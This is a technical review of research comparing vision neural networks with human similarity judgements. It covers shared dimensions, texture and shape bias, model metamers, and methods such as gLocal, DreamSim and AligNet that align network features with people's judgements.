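If any good learner finds the same structure in images, networks with different designs and training should share dimensions, and these should also be the dimensions they share with people. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, tested this on more than 200,000 dimensions. The dimensions were principal components, which are directions in a layer's features ordered by how much the features vary along them. They predicted each component from the features of every other network in a set, and called the median correlation its universality. They also predicted each component from brain scans of eight people who had viewed the same 872 photographs.

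Most dimensions of the networks' features scored close to zero on both universality and similarity to the brain, but a small group scored high on both. This was true of 20 copies of one classifier with different random starting values, 19 classifiers with different designs, and nine ResNet-50s trained on different tasks, some with labels and some without. The rank correlations between the two measures were between 0.61 and 0.68, partly because universal dimensions tend to be those along which the features vary most. After correcting for that, the correlations were between 0.29 and 0.40.

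The shared dimensions captured more than simple visual patterns. In the final feature layers of the nine ResNet-50s, picture similarities based on the 100 most universal dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.37 with similarities between human-written captions of the pictures, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions.

However, networks can share dimensions that aren't human-like. Untrained networks also shared dimensions, such as gradual changes in brightness across a picture, but these matched the brain much less well. Chen and Bonner point out that networks trained to count red pixels would all share a dimension for the number of red pixels.

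When Chen and Bonner kept only the five or ten most universal dimensions of each trained network, its RSA match with the brain stayed about the same or improved slightly. VGG-16 needed 40 dimensions to reproduce most of its agreement with people's judgements. These dimension counts aren't directly comparable, because principal components capture as much variation as possible in the first few dimensions, and brain scans measure something different from deliberate judgements.

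These results favour the view that networks can find human-like structure in images without labels. But the networks within each set had mostly learned from the same images, so those images could also explain what the networks share. A preliminary comparison of networks trained on different image collections, including faces and places, again found that the dimensions they shared matched the brain best.

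### Translating features and matching them

Predicting one network's dimension from another network's features doesn't show that the second network has a matching feature. Suppose one network has separate features for "animal" and "green", and another has one feature for their sum and one for their difference. Adding the second network's two features and halving the result recovers "animal" exactly, although neither feature matches it. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) distinguish translation, in which one network's features can be predicted from another's, from concept consistency, in which individual features match one to one. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, they found that training for one doesn't reliably produce the other.

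Chen and Bonner saw much the same pattern when they matched dimensions one to one. Mahner and colleagues used one-to-one matching from the start in their study of 162 networks. They split each network's similarities for 22,248 THINGS photographs into 50 dimensions, 8,100 in all. They measured a dimension's universality as its average squared cosine similarity with the matching dimensions in the other networks, corrected for chance. The highest score was 0.54, while repeated analyses of a single network typically reached 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions were only partly the same across networks.

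Online participants looked at the top 64 pictures for each of 1,059 dimensions and said whether the pictures shared a meaning, an appearance, both or neither. Among the least universal dimensions, 78% had no pattern that people could identify. Among the most universal, 4% had none, and 80% had a shared meaning, with or without a shared appearance. The most universal dimensions varied mainly between kinds of object, while the least universal varied mainly between photographs of the same kind of object.

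Neither test rules out that a dimension depends on surface features. Judging a dimension by its top pictures could miss errors like the one involving cages in VGG-16's "animal" dimension. Photographs of the same kind of object usually look alike, so a dimension that separates kinds of object may do so by texture or colour.

### What makes dimensions universal

Mahner and colleagues also looked at why some of the 162 networks had more universal dimensions than others. The networks' size, ImageNet accuracy and main type of design made no difference.

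The training task did matter among ResNet-50s trained on the same images. Dimensions were most universal in the networks that learned to classify objects or scenes, and least universal in the one that learned to remove noise. This fits the idea that learning categories helps, although all of these networks scored low compared with the full set. Among networks trained on the same captioned photographs, CLIP's dimensions were less universal than those of SimCLR, which ignored the captions. That difference wasn't statistically reliable, but with only nine networks, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

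A dimension's universality had almost no correlation (0.01) with how much it contributed to a network's similarities. A network can therefore share meaningful dimensions with many others while its distances depend just as much on dimensions specific to it. This helps reconcile the shared dimensions with VGG-16's emphasis on appearance. A linear probe can reduce the weight of the network-specific dimensions, which may be one reason it raises agreement with people so much.

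### Which features people can predict

A good test of a feature's name is whether it helps people predict what the feature will do. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) tested this in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* by asking people where a feature would respond in a new image, much as *Capability ≠ Interpretability* did.

The results were similar too. People predicted the features of supervised networks better than those of self-supervised networks and foundation models, which are large networks trained for general use. Networks that agreed more with people's broad similarity judgements again tended to have more predictable features, but agreement on fine differences wasn't linked to predictability. Colin was involved in both studies, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

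Agreement on fine differences was high in every network, which left little variation that could have correlated with interpretability. The study therefore can't show that a network with poor agreement on fine detail would be just as easy to interpret.

An interpretability researcher who sees a feature respond to dozens of animals will probably name it "animal" and expect it not to respond to an empty cage. The name would be accurate for most photographs but not for unusual ones, where an explanation of the network's behaviour is often most useful. Training on human labels may reduce this problem by making features follow human categories more closely, but VGG-16 was trained on labels and its "animal" dimension still included cages.

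In the study of 162 networks, people could not identify a meaning for most of the least universal dimensions, yet these dimensions contributed about as much to the networks' image similarities as the shared ones did. An explanation that covers only the dimensions people can name could therefore leave out much of what determines which images a network treats as similar.

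## Tests that separate surface appearance from category

Agreement with human judgments on ordinary photographs can't show why a network places a dog near a cat, because animals tend to look alike as well as share a category. Suppose a test set contains a dog, a cat, a leaf and a fern. One network gives two pictures a similarity of 1 if both or neither show an animal, and 0 otherwise. Another gives 1 if both are furry or both are green, and 0 otherwise. The two networks give the same similarities for all six pairs, so they get the same score against any human data.

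Replacing the cat with a lizard and the fern with a fluffy slipper makes appearance and category give different groupings. Grouping by kind puts the dog with the lizard and the slipper with the leaf, while grouping by surface puts the dog with the slipper and the lizard with the leaf. The correlation between the two tables falls from 1 to −0.5. Several research groups have built pictures on this principle.

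### A cat's outline with an elephant's skin

The best-known test dates from 2019, when Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues published *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. Their cue-conflict images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. People and networks name the object, and the researchers count how often the answer matches the shape (S) or the texture (T):

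shape bias = S / (S + T)

If a network's answer matches the shape for 20 of 100 images, the texture for 60 and neither for 20, its shape bias is 20/80 = 25%. People chose the shape about 96% of the time, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels did so about 22% of the time.

*On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) compared eight self-supervised networks with 24 supervised ones and found that most of the self-supervised networks also strongly prefer texture. The preference therefore occurs without labels, although labels are an obvious possible cause, since elephant skin alone is often enough to predict the label "elephant". The three versions of SimCLR had the weakest preference among the self-supervised networks, with 58% to 61% texture decisions, about the same as the supervised Inception-V3.

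Self-supervised networks don't output object labels, so each one needed a linear classifier trained on ImageNet labels. That classifier may have given texture more weight than the network's own distances between images do. Even so, Geirhos and colleagues point to earlier evidence that shape bias depends more on how training alters the images than on the training objective or the network's design. SimCLR's training distorts colours and blurs images, which probably makes surface cues less reliable.

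The networks also made mistakes on the same images as one another, whether or not they had learned from labels. The measure here is error consistency,

κ = (c − e) / (1 − e),

where c is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected by chance. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time should agree in this sense on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of images. If they actually agree on 78%, κ is 0.10/0.32, or about 0.31. Pairs of people averaged 0.32 on cue-conflict images, edge drawings and silhouettes. Pairs of networks were much more consistent with each other than with people, and pairs of one supervised and one self-supervised network were as consistent as pairs of the same type. Whatever makes these networks err differently from people, it isn't the labels alone.

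Larger networks have since narrowed the gap in shape bias. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) reported a shape bias of 87% for a version of ViT-22B, a very large network trained mostly on labelled images. Learning from labels therefore does not always produce a strong texture bias.

A high shape bias means only that a network relies more on shape than on texture, and both are aspects of surface appearance. A network that names every cat by its outline might still place a cat nearer to a cat-shaped cushion than to another animal, such as a fish.

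### Parts in the wrong places

A preference for shape can also rest on small pieces of contour, such as a pointed ear, regardless of where they are. Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022) tested this with synthetic images that contain the same complex features as a photograph but in scrambled positions. People easily picked out a natural photograph among scrambled versions, but networks trained on ImageNet could not. The same networks did predict people's performance when the odd picture came from a different category.

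An odd-one-out score on ordinary photographs would not reveal this failure, because a network can tell a dog from a candelabra by the dog's ears, fur and paws, even if it is barely sensitive to whether the ears are attached to the head.

Jagadeesh and Gardner found that the responses of brain regions selective for categories such as faces also failed to separate natural from scrambled objects. Reweighting these responses for each image separated the two better. People clearly perceive the difference, so later processing may use information that these regions contain but don't emphasise. If so, the networks may resemble one stage of human vision quite well but lack the processing that follows it.

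Visual anagrams test the arrangement of parts more directly. Each anagram uses one set of square patches to form two pictures of different objects, such as a wolf and an elephant, by changing the order of the patches. Both pictures contain the same local textures, so a network can only tell them apart by how the patches fit together. In *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues use anagrams to measure how sensitive networks are to arrangement and to trace how that sensitivity arises inside them. This measure is needed alongside shape bias because a network can classify images by shape almost as often as people do and still be fairly insensitive to arrangement.

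### The same outline in different categories

If texture and shape are both part of appearance, a test of category has to hold shape constant too. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, used 54 greyscale photographs that Bracci and Op de Beeck had chosen for this purpose. They show nine objects from each of six categories: minerals, animals, fruit and vegetables, musical instruments, sports equipment, and tools. Each object has a counterpart of similar shape in another category. Sixteen people arranged the pictures on a screen, by shape in one task and by category in the other.

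Distances between objects in three ImageNet classifiers (CaffeNet, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet) matched the shape arrangements with correlations between 0.3 and 0.4, close to the limit set by human agreement. They matched the category arrangements much less well, even though the networks had learned only to predict categories. This was still true when Kubilius and colleagues kept only the 23 objects that belong to ImageNet categories, so unfamiliar objects weren't the reason.

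GoogLeNet separated natural from man-made objects almost perfectly, including objects it had not been trained to name, while simpler models with hand-designed features captured none of the category structure. But the networks did about as well when given only black silhouettes, so outlines in this set must still carry clues to category despite the careful matching. A carrot and a screwdriver, for example, can have similar proportions but differ in how straight their edges are. The result therefore doesn't show that the networks grouped objects independently of appearance.

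Pixel overlap alone did not explain why the networks' shape similarities resembled people's. In another experiment, Kubilius and colleagues used nine invented shapes that combined three kinds of form (spiky, smooth or cube-like) with three proportions (tall, square or wide). People grouped the spiky shapes together whatever their proportions. The upper layers of the networks tended to do the same, while most simple models grouped the shapes by proportions. For 36 letters from six invented or fictional alphabets, the distances between letters in the networks explained all the variance in people's similarity judgements that any model could.

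Networks can use shape even though they prefer texture when the two conflict. Cue-conflict images test that preference, while silhouettes and invented shapes test how networks perform with little or no texture to use. When Kubilius and colleagues tested the networks on 61 familiar objects, naming accuracy was about 80–90% for colour drawings. It fell by about 15 percentage points for greyscale versions and by another 30 for silhouettes, on which the networks were about 20% worse than people.

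### Sketches and meaningless shapes

Line drawings remove colour and most texture, but people can still easily recognise the category. In *Using drawings and deep neural networks to characterize the building blocks*, Mukherjee and Rogers (2024) compared people's judgements of recognisable sketches with their judgements of shapes that have no category.

Mukherjee and Rogers used 128 sketches of birds, dogs, cars and chairs. They showed 85 people three sketches at a time and asked which of two was more similar to the third. From these choices, they built a two-dimensional map that places similar sketches close together. They did the same with 40 other people and 64 abstract shapes, each a variation on one of four base shapes. They then fitted regressions to predict positions on each map from the features of five networks, from the sketches' categories and parts, and from simple visual measures.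 The table gives the percentage of variance in the distances between pictures that each predictor explained by itself.

| Predictor | Sketches | Abstract shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Category: bird, dog, car or chair | 91 | – |
| Labelled parts, such as wings or wheels | 80 | – |
| CLIP, a vision transformer trained on captions | 84 | 79 |
| ResNet-18, trained on labels | 73 | 68 |
| VGG-19, trained on labels | 63 | 76 |
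| AlexNet, trained on labels | 56 | 72 |
| Vision transformer, trained on labels | 43 | 64 |
| Overall shape, ignoring size, position and rotation | 16 | 63 |
| Coarse layout of the drawing | 22 | 48 |
| Fine detail of the drawing | 17 | 34 |

For the sketches, which of four words applied to a drawing was a better predictor than any network's features. Once the regression included category, parts and the simple measures, adding a network's features explained at most one more percentage point of the variance. For the abstract shapes, which could not be sorted into named categories, network features explained 11 to 29 percentage points more than the simple measures alone, depending on the network and the dimension of the map.

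The 91% makes people's judgements look more categorical than they were. Most of the variation in the map comes from the wide gaps between birds, dogs, cars and chairs, and category covers all of it. But category gives no guidance when the target matches both options or neither. With 32 drawings in each category, exactly one option shares the target's category in only

2 × (31/127) × (96/126) ≈ 37%

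of random triplets. People agreed with one another on the remaining triplets more than category alone would predict. Within a category, the coarse layout of the drawing explained half of the variance on average. People therefore used category first and appearance as well, and only a combination of network features and other measures predicted their choices as well as people predicted one another.

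CLIP explained 84% of the sketch map by itself, so the networks' small contribution also doesn't mean that they lacked the relevant information. CLIP did well mainly because it separated the four categories more cleanly than the other networks did, and this overlapped with what the category words already explained. The label-trained vision transformer, which has the same type of design, explained only 43%. This suggests that captions, or CLIP's far larger set of training images, help a network carry its categories over from photographs to drawings.

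CLIP leads on the abstract shapes only after fitting. When Mukherjee and Rogers used each network's distances directly to predict people's choices, CLIP did worst of the five. It has many features, and a lot of them seem to capture things that people ignore in shapes like these.

Recognising a drawing doesn't require captions, or even language. *The representation of object drawings and sketches* (2020) showed that the early and middle layers of a network trained on photographs have features good enough for recognising drawings, once the later layers have been adjusted on drawings. In *Probing the Neural Basis of Visual Abstraction*, Qudrat, Taghian Alamooti and colleagues tested two macaques on 1,000 images from ten categories and found that they recognised sketches about as well as AlexNet. By contrast, Mukherjee and Rogers cite older evidence that chimpanzees who learned a response to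 photographs didn't extend it to line drawings. The ability to recognise sketches may depend on how much practice an animal or a network gets with them.

### Monkeys, children and adults

Researchers can also test the shift from appearance to more abstract properties in steps. Li, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, gave three matching tasks to macaques, US children, US adults and the Tsimane, an Indigenous people of lowland Bolivia. In each task, the participant sees a sample and picks the option that goes with it. One task depends on similarity in look and meaning, another on how regular a geometric shape is, and the most abstract on relations between things. Li and colleagues also computed the choices of more than 200 pretrained networks.

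As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' choices moved further from those of adults, and so did the monkeys'. But the networks' similarity tables shared structure with those of every human group. A network can therefore share some of people's similarity structure and still choose differently from them when the task depends on a relation.

Li and colleagues propose that networks which fail to behave like adults may resemble an earlier stage of development or evolution. The networks differ from adults in the same direction as monkeys do, but this is weak evidence for the proposal, because two observers can be equally far from adult performance and make unrelated mistakes. The proposal needs evidence that networks and monkeys fail on the same items for the same reasons.

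Another abstract of the study, *Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (2025), reports that larger networks sometimes did better on geometry and relations, but that greater size could worsen the match with people's semantic structure. Language and more varied training data both helped transformers with regular shapes. The benefit from language suggests that the good performance did not come only from seeing objects in photographs, because language should then have made little difference to a task about triangles and squares.

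### Images that are identical only to a network

The tests so far use pictures that a researcher thought of in advance, but test pictures can also be generated from the network's own features. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated what they call model metamers, images that are physically different from a photograph but produce almost the same representation at a chosen layer.

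A layer that discards information makes metamers possible. If a layer only averages two neighbouring pixels, the pairs (2, 6) and (5, 3) both become 4, and no later layer can recover the difference. To make a metamer of a photograph x, the researchers start with random noise x′ and adjust its pixels to reduce

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖,

where f(x) is the representation at the chosen layer. The network's weights stay fixed. They accept the result only if the two representations match far better than those of unrelated images and the network assigns both images to the same category.

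If a network ignores the same things people do, its metamers of a dog should still look like a dog. Feather and colleagues asked 22 people to sort metamers from five standard ImageNet classifiers into 16 categories. Metamers from early layers were easy to recognise. Those from the last layers often looked like noise, and people sorted them correctly at close to the chance rate of 6%. Five networks trained on larger datasets produced the same pattern.

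Metamers from the final stages of four self-supervised networks were no more recognisable than those from supervised networks of the same design, although some of the four had more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages. Labels are therefore not what makes final-stage metamers hard to recognise. Texture bias is not the cause either. Feather and colleagues tested two networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet whose altered textures push networks to rely more on shape. These networks' metamers were as hard to recognise as those of ordinary networks.

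A network's late layers place the noise-like image very close to the dog, much closer to it than any cat is. A set of ordinary photographs would not reveal this because it contains no such images. Under the working definition of a human-like concept, the network's group of dogs extends to images that no person would include.

Adversarial training reduced the problem more than any other change to the training images. At every step, it looks for the worst tiny change of the kind that made a classifier see an apple as a toaster, and teaches the network to resist it:

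minimise over w: Σ max L(w, x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here w stands for the network's weights, L is its error on an image x with label y, δ is the change, and ε limits the size of the change. In experiments with 20 people each, networks trained this way had clearly more recognisable metamers. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Still, people could not fully recognise the late-layer metamers of any network.

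Resistance to attack doesn't explain the improvement by itself. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between resistance and the recognisability of metamers was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally resistant, but the one that smooths the image before discarding detail had much more recognisable metamers. This suggests that some of the mismatch comes from architecture.

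The best predictor of whether people would recognise a network's metamers was whether other networks did. If a metamer of a dog image looks like noise to people, a second network usually doesn't recognise it as a dog either. Much of the mismatch between networks and people is therefore specific to individual networks, which fits the evidence that the dimensions many networks share are closer to people's than those particular to one network.

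### Fooling a perceptual metric

A perceptual metric built on a classifier's features has the same weaknesses. Metamers show that the distance between two images at a single late layer can be close to zero even when the images look nothing alike. Metrics such as LPIPS are less prone to this failure because they also compare early layers, where a noise-like metamer differs from the original.

Image similarity metrics built on neural networks are still vulnerable to deliberate attacks. *E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) showed that images can be changed so that their LPIPS distances sharply contradict human judgement. A metric that matches human judgement on blur and compression can therefore fail badly on a change designed to exploit its features. This is a practical problem when software optimizes for the metric, because a program searching for images with a low distance may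 find ones that don't look right.

To fix this, they applied the same random transformations, such as shifts and changes of scale, to both images and averaged the resulting distances. A change that depends on one exact alignment of pixels then loses most of its effect. The averaged metric resisted attacks much better and kept its agreement with human judgements, so the usefulness of these features does not depend on their fragility.

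### How far people rely on texture

One reply to the evidence of texture bias is that primate vision uses texture too. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* describes recordings from macaque inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of object vision, as the animals viewed objects that varied independently in shape, texture and pose. Texture influenced the responses more than shape did. In *Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization*, people could tell some categories apart above chance even in the simplest images, which kept little more than texture. They did best with broad categories, natural objects and colour images.

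Texture may therefore help people most on the broad comparisons that dominate similarity benchmarks. This doesn't imply that people depend on texture as much as networks do, because they can use it when no other cue is available and still name the cat in an image that gives a cat the skin texture of an elephant.

The task a network is trained on also affects which cue it relies on. Strehle and Tong (2025), in *Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like shape bias in face similarity judgments*, used a three-dimensional model of faces to test a network trained to recognise people. The similarities it computed between faces depended on face shape much as human judgements do. Identifying individuals may require shape information that separating elephants from cats doesn't.

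Changing the training images can help even when the labels stay the same. In *Better Models Through Worse Images*, Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) measured how much blur or noise people could tolerate and still recognise an object, using 800 images from 16 categories. They then trained AlexNet and VGG-19 on those categories with clear, blurred or noisy images, or with simulated snow, fog and rain. Every network trained on degraded images matched human thresholds better than those trained on clear ones. Training on noise gave the closest match, while training on blur improved tolerance of the widest range of degradation. Mild noise and simulated weather helped much less, so the training images apparently have to lose most of their fine surface detail before a network learns to recognise objects without it.

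These improvements are mostly in recognition, and none shows that the network's distances now follow category instead of shape. The 54 matched photographs test this most directly, but Kubilius and colleagues used them on three classifiers that are now over a decade old. CLIP cleanly separates sketched birds, dogs, cars and chairs, which suggests that a caption-trained network might do better on the photographs. But birds and chairs also have very different outlines, so the sketches don't show whether CLIP would group a carrot with a round tomato or with the similarly shaped screwdriver.

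## Training networks on human similarity judgements

Networks trained on labels still gain a lot from training on people's similarity judgements, so the labels had not already given them human-like similarity. The kind of training that works gives a clue to what the networks lacked. If a linear map of frozen features is enough, the network probably had the information already but weighted it differently from people. The information may have been missing if researchers have to retrain the network's layers.

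### Moving the broad groups and keeping near neighbours

A linear probe fitted to odd-one-out choices raises agreement with people, but it can damage the features for other uses. Most THINGS triplets contain three unrelated objects, so the probe can fit most choices without preserving finer differences, such as a dog's pose. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) compared each ImageNet test photograph's nearest neighbour in CLIP before and after applying a probe. Only 12.2% of the photographs kept the same neighbour.

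Their solution, the global-local or gLocal transform, is also a linear map, Wx + b, but its fitting minimises

(1 − α) L_global + α L_local + λ‖W − w̄I‖²

L_global is the usual odd-one-out loss. In the last term, I is the identity matrix and w̄ is the average of the numbers on W's diagonal, so the penalty is zero when W only scales all the features by the same amount. The new part is

L_local = −1/(m² − m) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log qᵢⱼ,

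which runs over all pairs of m ImageNet photographs. For each photograph i, a softmax turns its original cosine similarities to the others into shares pᵢⱼ that add up to 1, with larger shares for closer photographs. The shares qᵢⱼ are the same thing after the transformation. Suppose a photograph of a dog has only two neighbours, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2. If the map leaves them alone, the dog adds 0.50 to the sum. If it swaps them, the dog adds 1.33.

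The table gives results for one version of CLIP, ViT-L/14. In few-shot learning, a simple classifier is trained on five labelled examples of each class. In anomaly detection, the network is given images of one class and has to flag images of any other. The anomaly score is how often, as a percentage, the network rates an image from another class as more anomalous than one from the given class, so guessing gives 50%.

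| | Original | Ordinary probe | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out agreement, THINGS | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Images that keep their nearest neighbour | 100% | 12.2% | 76.3% |
| Few-shot accuracy, average | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| Anomaly detection, average | 90.16% | 92.79% | 95.19% |

Nearly all of the gain in agreement can therefore be achieved by rearranging the broad groups while leaving near neighbours in place. In CLIP's original features, a cat was slightly closer to a traffic light (a distance of 0.285) than a curry was to scrambled egg (0.303). The gLocal transform increased the distance between the cat and the traffic light to 0.98, and between the curry and the egg to 0.40. The ordinary probe put the curry and the egg within 0.005 of each other, making them almost indistinguishable.

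The benefits were largest on tasks that depend on broad groups. In one test, the classifier sorted images into 13 very broad classes, and the test images showed kinds of object not in the training examples. Accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. On a set of textures, accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point, and it fell by about one point for two other versions of CLIP.

As a control, Muttenthaler and colleagues replaced every human answer with one of the two objects the person had not picked. Fitting to these wrong answers either changed nothing or made the features worse for other tasks, so the improvement depends on the content of the human judgements.

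The transform did little for four ImageNet classifiers. ResNet-50 improved from 49.3% to 59.2% on the 13 broad classes but got worse on finer ones, and anomaly detection got worse in 35 of 36 comparisons. Muttenthaler and colleagues conjecture that the transform works only if a network already represents the concepts people use to organise objects, and that ImageNet classifiers may not. CLIP apparently represents these concepts but arranges them badly. This may be because contrastive training pulls matching items together and pushes others away, but once two clusters are far apart, their exact positions hardly affect the loss.

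### DreamSim and judgements about appearance

Fu and colleagues used a different kind of human judgement to train their metric, DreamSim, and changed the networks themselves. Their NIGHTS triplets show the same kind of thing in every picture, so people had to compare pose, perspective, the colour of the main object or the number of items. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their features, and the training loss for a triplet is

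max(0, 0.05 − (d_rejected − d_chosen)),

where d_chosen is the distance from the reference to the picture people chose and d_rejected is the distance to the other one. If these are 0.30 and 0.32, the order is right but the gap is only 0.02, so the loss is 0.03. Once the gap reaches 0.05, the triplet has no further effect.

The best-known version of DreamSim combines features from DINO, a self-supervised network, and from CLIP and OpenCLIP, which are image-text models. Fu and colleagues trained these networks with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. They found that this matched human judgements better than retraining all the weights.

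*Learning New Dimensions of Human Visual Similarity using Synthetic Data*, an MIT thesis on the DreamSim metric, reports that DreamSim depends heavily on foreground objects and on what the image shows, but also responds to colour and layout. DreamSim did better than earlier learned metrics and large unmodified vision networks at finding similar images and at reconstructing an image from its features. These results held for real photographs, although all the training images were synthetic. DreamSim's advantage is in comparing whole pictures, since it is hardly better than LPIPS on the BAPPS patches distorted by neural networks.

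### Better at counting, worse at naming

In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether human judgements improve a network's features in general, beyond helping it predict similarity. They tuned five networks and the DreamSim combination on 13,900 NIGHTS triplets.

The tuned networks were better at tasks that depend on layout and on particular objects. They counted the objects in a picture more accurately in 35 of 36 comparisons. When matching a customer's snapshot of a garment to the shop's photograph of it, CLIP's first choice was right 8.6% of the time, up from 4.6%, and the DreamSim combination's was right 23.4% of the time, up from 13.5%. The tuned networks also marked out objects better in 16 of 20 comparisons and estimated depth better in 27 of 36. Most of the comparisons without improvement involved DINOv2, which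 had already been trained on some of the test datasets.

The tuning lowered accuracy on ordinary image classification in 34 of 36 cases across six sets of natural photographs. DINOv2's accuracy at telling breeds of cats and dogs apart, for example, fell from 95.9% to 89.7%. This is unsurprising, because tuning on NIGHTS trains a network to place two pictures close together when they share a pose and a colour, while a breed classifier needs to separate two similar-looking dogs of different breeds.

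Extra training alone doesn't explain the benefits. Sundaram and colleagues repeated the tuning with the same number of triplets from three other sources. Triplets of distorted patches from BAPPS had little effect on counting and garment retrieval, and the same was true of triplets made from ImageNet labels, in which two images shared a category. THINGS triplets made both tasks worse. A network originally trained on generated images also improved, so the synthetic look of the NIGHTS images doesn't explain the benefits either.

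The amount of tuning also mattered. Garment retrieval improved quickly at first, then declined after about 1,000 training steps, though it stayed above its level before tuning. A network can overfit to a small set of judgements, and THINGS poses a particular risk because its millions of judgements cover only 1,854 photographs.

### AligNet, step by step

AligNet, which Muttenthaler and colleagues published in *Nature* in November 2025, gets around the shortage of photographs by producing artificial judgements. The method has four steps:

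1. **Fit a teacher.** The teacher is a large image-text model, SigLIP-So400m, with a linear map fitted to THINGS. The map raised its odd-one-out agreement from 44.2% to 61.7%. Instead of matching single answers, it matches estimated probabilities for each of the three pairs in a triplet, which come from VICE, the statistical model of people's choices. The teacher therefore also learns which triplets people find ambiguous.
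2. **Cluster ImageNet.** The researchers compute the teacher's features for about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and sort them into clusters automatically, without using the labels.
3. **Make triplets.** They draw 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. The teacher's three similarities give a probability for each pair.
4. **Train students.** Other pretrained networks, called students, learn to reproduce these probabilities. All of a student's weights can change, but a penalty keeps them near their starting values.

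For each triplet, the student's loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p log(p/q),

where p is the teacher's probability for a pair, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the three pairs. Suppose the teacher gives 0.7 to pairing the dog with the lizard, 0.2 to the lizard with the leaf and 0.1 to the dog with the leaf, while the student gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The loss is 0.59 − 0.22 + 0 = 0.37, and training moves the lizard towards the dog. The loss falls to zero only when the student matches all three probabilities, so a student that picks the right pair too confidently still has something to learn.

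Muttenthaler and colleagues got better results by training students with ImageNet images than by tuning them directly on the THINGS choices. The directly tuned students agreed less well with held-out THINGS choices than AligNet students did, and they usually became worse than the original networks at classifying ImageNet photographs from one example per class.

### Results by type of original training

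Two comparisons help show where AligNet's gains come from. The first keeps the student's features frozen and adds only a linear map, fitted to THINGS as the teacher's was. The second, plain distillation, runs steps 2 to 4 with a teacher not fitted to human judgements. The next table shows agreement with the human choices in THINGS. Its last column shows the linear map's gain as a share of AligNet's.

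| Student | Original training | Original | Plain distillation | Linear map | AligNet | Linear share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | ImageNet labels | 39.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 59.4% | 53% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 34.9% | 47.5% | 45.5% | 60.5% | 41% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet labels | 34.8% | 49.3% | 44.4% | 60.8% | 37% |
| DINOv1 | Images alone | 46.8% | 47.9% | 56.8% | 60.6% | 73% |
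| DINOv2 | Images alone | 51.2% | 49.5% | 60.5% | 62.1% | 85% |
| CapPa | Writing captions | 40.6% | 47.0% | 61.0% | 62.1% | 95% |
| SigLIP | Matching captions | 43.2% | 46.4% | 61.5% | 62.5% | 95% |

The seven students start up to 16 points apart and end within about three points of one another. The three networks trained on labels start lowest, and the two larger of these, ViT-B and ViT-L, gain the most.

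The Levels dataset separates broad distinctions from fine ones. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which each student's choice matched the majority human choice.

| Student | Broad: original | Broad: plain distillation | Broad: linear | Broad: AligNet | Fine: original | Fine: plain distillation | Fine: linear | Fine: AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.1 | 56.2 | 41.0 | 67.7 | 46.0 | 57.0 | 42.7 | 60.0 |
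| DINOv1 | 52.4 | 55.9 | 57.8 | 65.7 | 62.9 | 59.8 | 60.9 | 62.9 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 | 49.4 | 66.1 | 68.6 | 57.7 | 55.3 | 55.7 | 62.2 |
| CapPa | 43.0 | 53.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 | 49.4 | 57.2 | 53.1 | 60.2 |
| SigLIP | 46.9 | 51.7 | 68.2 | 68.5 | 53.4 | 57.4 | 57.7 | 60.9 |

Agreement with human judgements improved most on broad distinctions, where every AligNet student predicted the majority's choice more often than a typical participant matched it (61.9%). On class-boundary triplets, the models had little room to improve, except for CapPa, which rose from 70.4% to 93.1%.

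Peterson and colleagues' ratings show the same pattern. On the set that mixes different kinds of object, AligNet raised ViT-B's rank correlation with human ratings from 0.09 to 0.70. Within single domains, it helped with animals and automobiles but made no clear difference for fruit, vegetables or furniture. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest this is because THINGS contains more animals and vehicles.

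The students also became unsure about more of the triplets that people were unsure about. On broad triplets, the unmodified networks' uncertainty was barely related to people's response times. After AligNet, the rank correlations were 0.48 to 0.51 according to the paper, but about 0.4 according to its supplement. Plain distillation helped less, and for DINOv2 it made the match worse at all three levels. Some improvement was likely because AligNet trains students on probabilities, but it doesn't train them on response times.

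### Effects on other tasks

AligNet improved performance on new tasks more consistently than the NIGHTS tuning did. With one labelled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. But the SigLIP students got slightly worse on corrupted images and on drawings and sculptures. Scores on BAPPS barely changed.

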